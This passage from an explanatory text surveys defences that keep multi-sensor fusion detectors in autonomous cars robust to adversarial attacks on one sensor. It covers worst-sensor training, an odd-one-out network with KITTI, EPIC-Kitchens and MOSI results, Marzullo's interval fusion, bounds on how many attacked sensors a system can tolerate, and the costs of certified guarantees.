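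How the detector merges features also mattered. AVOD normally averages matching channels from the two sensors. Kim and Ghosh replaced the average with a layer that learns which channels to mix, which raised the worst-sensor score from 41.8 to 54.0 without noise in training. Combining this layer with worst-sensor training gave 60.4, slightly less than worst-sensor training with ordinary averaging.

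They did not test optimized attacks. Yang and colleagues later adapted the method to their own three-stream detector and trained it on single-stream attacks. Under optimized attacks, its average precision for KITTI cars was between 4 and 9 out of 100, depending on the attacked stream. Their adaptation may not have been the best possible, since it served as a baseline for a competing defence. Still, the result is not surprising, because balancing the sensors limits the influence of each one without removing it, and an optimized disturbance can do a lot of damage even through a sensor with limited influence. Wang and colleagues had mixed results when they trained on attacks against both sensors.

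### A missing sensor and a deceptive one

Sensor dropout, also called modality dropout, is another way to reduce dependence on one sensor. At each training step, the procedure may replace one sensor's stream, chosen at random, with zeros, so the network has to predict from what remains. This prepares it for a broken cable or a camera that stops sending images. It should also counteract greedy learning, in which a network makes too little use of the stream it learns from more slowly, because the network sometimes has to predict from that stream alone.

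A network can handle a missing sensor much more easily than one that reports false values, because a blank stream is easy to recognize. For example, the linear model with two distance sensors gives sensor A a weight of 0.8 and sensor B a weight of 0.2. A network trained with dropout could learn to give B a weight of 1 whenever A is blank. But if the true distance is 20 metres and an attacker makes A report 45, neither stream is blank, so the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 and the estimate is 40 metres.

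On KITTI, Yang and colleagues' detector had an average precision of 93.5 for cars when it used a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a stereo depth map. A detector trained without the camera image scored 90.4, about 3 points lower. When the researchers attacked the image, the three-input detector's score fell by 79 points to 14.3.

The two-stream models show what accuracy is possible without the image, but they were trained separately. A network trained with dropout might do somewhat worse because it has to handle every combination of streams with the same weights. Still, it could probably recover most of the lost accuracy on KITTI if there were a way to identify the attacked stream and blank it out.

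### Finding the stream that disagrees

Yang and colleagues built a defence around that idea. It starts from a feature-level model with three separate feature extractors, already trained on clean data. They add a small "odd-one-out" network that compares the three sets of features and estimates four probabilities, one for each stream being the attacked one and one for all three being clean. The model also fuses the features in four ways, leaving out a different stream in three of them and using every stream in the fourth. The final features are a weighted sum:

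$$z=p_1e_1+p_2e_2+p_3e_3+p_4e_4$$

Here *p*₁ is the estimated probability that stream 1 is attacked, and *e*₁ is the result of fusing the other two streams. The last term, *p*₄*e*₄, covers the case in which all streams are clean. If *p*₁ is 0.95 and *p*₄ is 0.05, stream 1 can affect the result only through *p*₄*e*₄ and through its influence on the probabilities.

The model receives each training example once clean and once with each stream attacked. It learns both to identify the attacked stream and to give the right answer. The feature extractors stay fixed, so only about 3 per cent of the parameters needed training on KITTI.

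Yang and colleagues tested the defence on KITTI, the cooking videos of EPIC-Kitchens and the film reviews of MOSI. The KITTI scores below are average precision for cars. The other scores are the percentage of actions named correctly in EPIC-Kitchens and the percentage of reviews correctly judged positive or negative in MOSI. The last column gives the score of a model trained without the attacked stream, which the researchers treat as the upper bound.

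| Task | Attacked stream | Standard model | With the defence | Model without that stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | none | 93.5 | 90.6 | – |
| KITTI | camera image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| KITTI | LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| KITTI | stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | none | 30.2 | 31.4 | – |
| EPIC-Kitchens | images | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
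| EPIC-Kitchens | sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| MOSI | none | 79.8 | 82.0 | – |
| MOSI | sound | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| MOSI | video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| MOSI | text | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The defence recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced accuracy on clean data only slightly. It outperformed the best earlier defences the researchers tested by 20 to 48 points on KITTI, 8 to 25 on EPIC-Kitchens and 3 to 7 on MOSI.

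These results are more convincing because the attacker knew the full defence, including the odd-one-out network, and could try to make that network identify the wrong stream as the attacked one. The earlier defences did nearly as well as the new one against a weaker attack on EPIC-Kitchens, which was computed on a single-stream model and then transferred. A test with only transferred attacks would have hidden most of the difference between the defences.

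The attacks used a search of only ten steps, and a longer search might do more damage. The researchers altered the data digitally and never attacked two streams at once. If a pattern disturbed both the image and the stereo depth map, the clean LiDAR data would be the stream that disagreed with the other two.

The odd-one-out network worked best where the streams were most redundant. On KITTI it classified 94 to 98 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On EPIC-Kitchens, where the streams are more complementary, it was right in 67 to 89 per cent of cases and raised a false alarm on a third of the clean clips.

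To check whether this network was responsible for the improvement, the researchers replaced its output with random guesses. On KITTI, the score for cars under attack fell to between 1 and 18, so identifying the right stream was essential. On MOSI, the version with random guesses scored 74.5 per cent when the sound was attacked, slightly more than the real defence, and 63.0 per cent when the text was attacked. Much of the gain on MOSI must have come from training the later layers on attacked data.

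On MOSI they also compared the defence with adversarial training of the whole network. The adversarially trained network was 0.4 to 3.8 points more accurate under attack, but scored 61.2 per cent on clean data, compared with 82.0 per cent for the defence. Oddly, it did better on attacked data than on clean data. It may have been trained on too little clean data, in which case the comparison exaggerates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

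### When two sensors contradict each other

The odd-one-out defence needs a majority of clean streams, which a car with one camera and one LiDAR doesn't have when either is attacked. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, worked out what can be concluded in such cases. He was writing about industrial control, where a program might read a chemical reactor's temperature from several thermometers.

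In his method, each sensor reports an interval that contains the true value unless the sensor is faulty. If at most *f* of the *n* sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. The algorithm returns the range from the smallest to the largest value that meets this condition.

Suppose a camera puts an obstacle at 18 to 22 metres and a LiDAR puts it at 30 to 32 metres. If neither sensor is faulty, the true distance must lie in both intervals. The intervals don't overlap, so at least one sensor must be wrong. If one sensor may be faulty, the true distance must lie in at least one interval, so the combined range is 18 to 32 metres. This range includes distances between 22 and 30 metres, which are in neither interval.

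A third sensor, a radar, reports 29 to 33 metres. The true distance must lie in at least two of the three intervals. Only the LiDAR and radar intervals overlap, so the true distance is between 30 and 32 metres. The camera's interval lies entirely outside this range, which identifies the camera as faulty.

A third sensor has to be precise enough to show which of the other two is faulty. If the radar reported 20 to 34 metres, it would overlap with both of them. The distances covered by at least two sensors would then be 20 to 22 and 30 to 32 metres, so the algorithm would return 20 to 32 metres without identifying a faulty sensor.

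| Readings, in metres | Faulty sensors allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| camera 18–22, LiDAR 30–32 | 0 | contradiction |
| camera 18–22, LiDAR 30–32 | 1 | 18–32 |
| camera 18–22, LiDAR 30–32, radar 29–33 | 1 | 30–32, camera faulty |
| camera 18–22, LiDAR 30–32, radar 20–34 | 1 | 20–32 |

Even a wide range can be useful if the designer decides in advance how to act on it. Marzullo gives the example of a safety valve on a pressure vessel. The valve opens if any pressure in the range is dangerous, and the operator accepts that it will sometimes open needlessly. A car could likewise brake if any distance in the range is too short. An attacker who falsifies the readings of one of two sensors could then no longer hide a nearby obstacle by making it seem further away, but could make the car brake needlessly by making an obstacle seem closer.

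An attacker who knows the method can avoid detection by keeping the false reading close to the others. If the LiDAR gives 30 to 32 metres and the precise radar gives 29 to 33, a false camera reading of 26 to 30 metres overlaps with both, so the camera no longer stands out as faulty. Even though the check misses the attack, the clean sensors limit the damage. The combined range becomes 29 to 32 metres, with its lower end moved by only one metre.

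In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used proof-checking software to confirm that the range always contains the true value, provided the assumption about the number of faulty sensors holds. He generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, because a tiny change in a reading can make the result of Marzullo's method jump. In the example, a false camera reading of 26 to 29 metres just touches the radar's interval and gives a result of 29 to 32 metres. If the camera's upper limit were a millimetre lower, the result would be 30 to 32 metres.

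Marzullo also distinguishes failures the system can recognize from arbitrary ones. If the system can recognize every failed sensor, for example because failed sensors stop reporting, one working sensor out of *n* is enough. If a sensor can fail by reporting a plausible but false interval, the working sensors must be in the majority. A system with three sensors can therefore tolerate two missing sensors but only one deceptive sensor. If the deceptive sensor can also report an arbitrarily wide interval, the system needs four sensors to guarantee a result no wider than the interval of some working sensor.

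### How many attacked sensors a system can tolerate

A car also has a record of earlier readings, which might help to expose a false sensor. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied how much such a record can help. They consider a system whose state *x*, such as a position and a speed, changes by a known linear rule:

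$$x^{(t+1)}=Ax^{(t)},\qquad y^{(t)}=Cx^{(t)}+e^{(t)}$$

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes, and *C* describes what the sensors measure. The attack *e* can take any value for an attacked sensor and is zero for the others.

They prove that the system can recover the true state despite *q* attacked sensors if and only if any two different states would produce different readings in more than 2*q* sensors at some point in the record. If two states produce different readings in only 2*q* sensors, an attacker can make *q* of those sensors match the wrong state. The other *q* still match the true state, so the readings fit both states equally well.

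So the number of attacked sensors must be less than half the total. Almost all systems of this kind reach that limit, which allows no attacked sensors out of two, one out of three or four, and two out of five. A longer record doesn't help beyond a certain length.

Suppose a camera reports the distance to an obstacle as 20, 18 and 16 metres, while a LiDAR reports 31, 29 and 27. In both sequences, the obstacle gets 2 metres closer at each step. Each sequence is plausible on its own, so these readings are not enough to identify which sensor is under attack.

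The limit assumes that the system follows a known linear rule, that there is no ordinary noise, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout and can make them report anything. Traffic is less predictable and real sensors are noisy, which makes recovery harder. But a real attacker may be able to make only small changes, and a car may have other information about what is likely, such as a map. Fawzi and colleagues note that such limits on the attack or the state could be taken into account, but they don't pursue this.

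The limit refers to the number of sensors that an attacker has to take over separately. Two cameras facing the same printed patch may fail together, so the second adds little protection. A single object that misleads camera, LiDAR and radar at once leaves none of the three to rely on.

### Consistency checks with early fusion

Input-level fusion makes these checks harder. The odd-one-out defence compares separate camera and LiDAR features, which a model such as YOLO-Early doesn't produce. A check could instead compare the raw data before the merge, for example by testing whether colour edges in the camera image match edges in the depth data. But many colour edges, such as those of road markings, have no matching depth edge, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack.

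Another option is to run a separate monitor, such as a LiDAR-only detector, alongside the fused detector. An attack on the camera cannot change this monitor's output. If the fused detector misses a pedestrian that the monitor detects, the conflict is visible regardless of the stage at which the fused detector merges its sensor streams. For some detectors, such as BEVFusion-PKU, the monitor would be nearly as accurate as the fused model.

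The conflict is hard to resolve. Adding a camera-only detector and taking a majority vote among the three models can give the wrong answer, because the camera-only and fused detectors use the same images and their votes are therefore not independent. If a camera attack hides a pedestrian from both, they outvote the LiDAR-only detector, which is right.

A safer rule is to brake for any object that either the fused detector or the LiDAR monitor finds. This prevents the camera from hiding objects that the monitor detects, but the car also brakes for the monitor's false detections. At ten scans per second, a monitor with one false object in every thousand scans would cause a false alarm every 100 seconds. Requiring an object to appear in several consecutive scans would reduce false alarms but delay braking. The rule also gives an attacker who can spoof the LiDAR an easy way to stop the car.

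Comparing final outputs also seems to work less well than comparing features. Yang and colleagues tested a version of their odd-one-out network that compared the boxes and confidences from separate single-stream detectors. When the camera image was attacked on KITTI, this version identified the attacked stream in 86.8 per cent of cases, while the version that compared features did so in 93.5 per cent. When the stereo depth map was attacked, the full model's average precision for cyclists was 44.9 with the output comparison and 84.7 with the feature comparison. The researchers suggest that features contain useful context that the outputs lack.

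A separate monitor can therefore add a consistency check to early fusion, but the check would probably be less effective than one that feature-level fusion allows. Also running separate feature extractors and comparing their features could make the check as effective, but the car would then need most of the computing power of a feature-level model in addition to that of the early-fusion model.

### Guarantees and what they cost

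A defence that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a stronger one. A certified guarantee is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

A majority vote among three separate single-sensor classifiers gives a simple guarantee of this kind. If all three are right, an attacker who controls one of them cannot change the result, however large the disturbance. If only two are right, attacking one of those two can change it. Suppose each classifier is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is then right on 97.2 per cent of clean inputs, but the guarantee covers only the 72.9 per cent on which all three are right. The vote also has to count each answer equally, because averaging uncapped raw scores would let one attacked classifier outweigh the other two.

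The guarantees in *SAGG* (2026) and *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) hold only for disturbances below a certain size. They cover attacks that change a whole stream slightly, but may not cover a patch that changes a small area completely. Neither guarantee applies to input-level fusion.

After testing camera-radar models in 2026, Zhou and colleagues recommended that future designs estimate each sensor's reliability, check the sensors against each other and switch to a fallback when one degrades severely. They did not test these ideas. They also warned that adversarial training requires a lot of computing power and can still fail against new kinds of attack.

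If a system discards data, attackers may be able to make it discard genuine data. Hallyburton and colleagues did this to the LiDAR check CARLO, making it reject real cars. A fallback that switches off suspicious sensors would need to withstand the same kind of attack.
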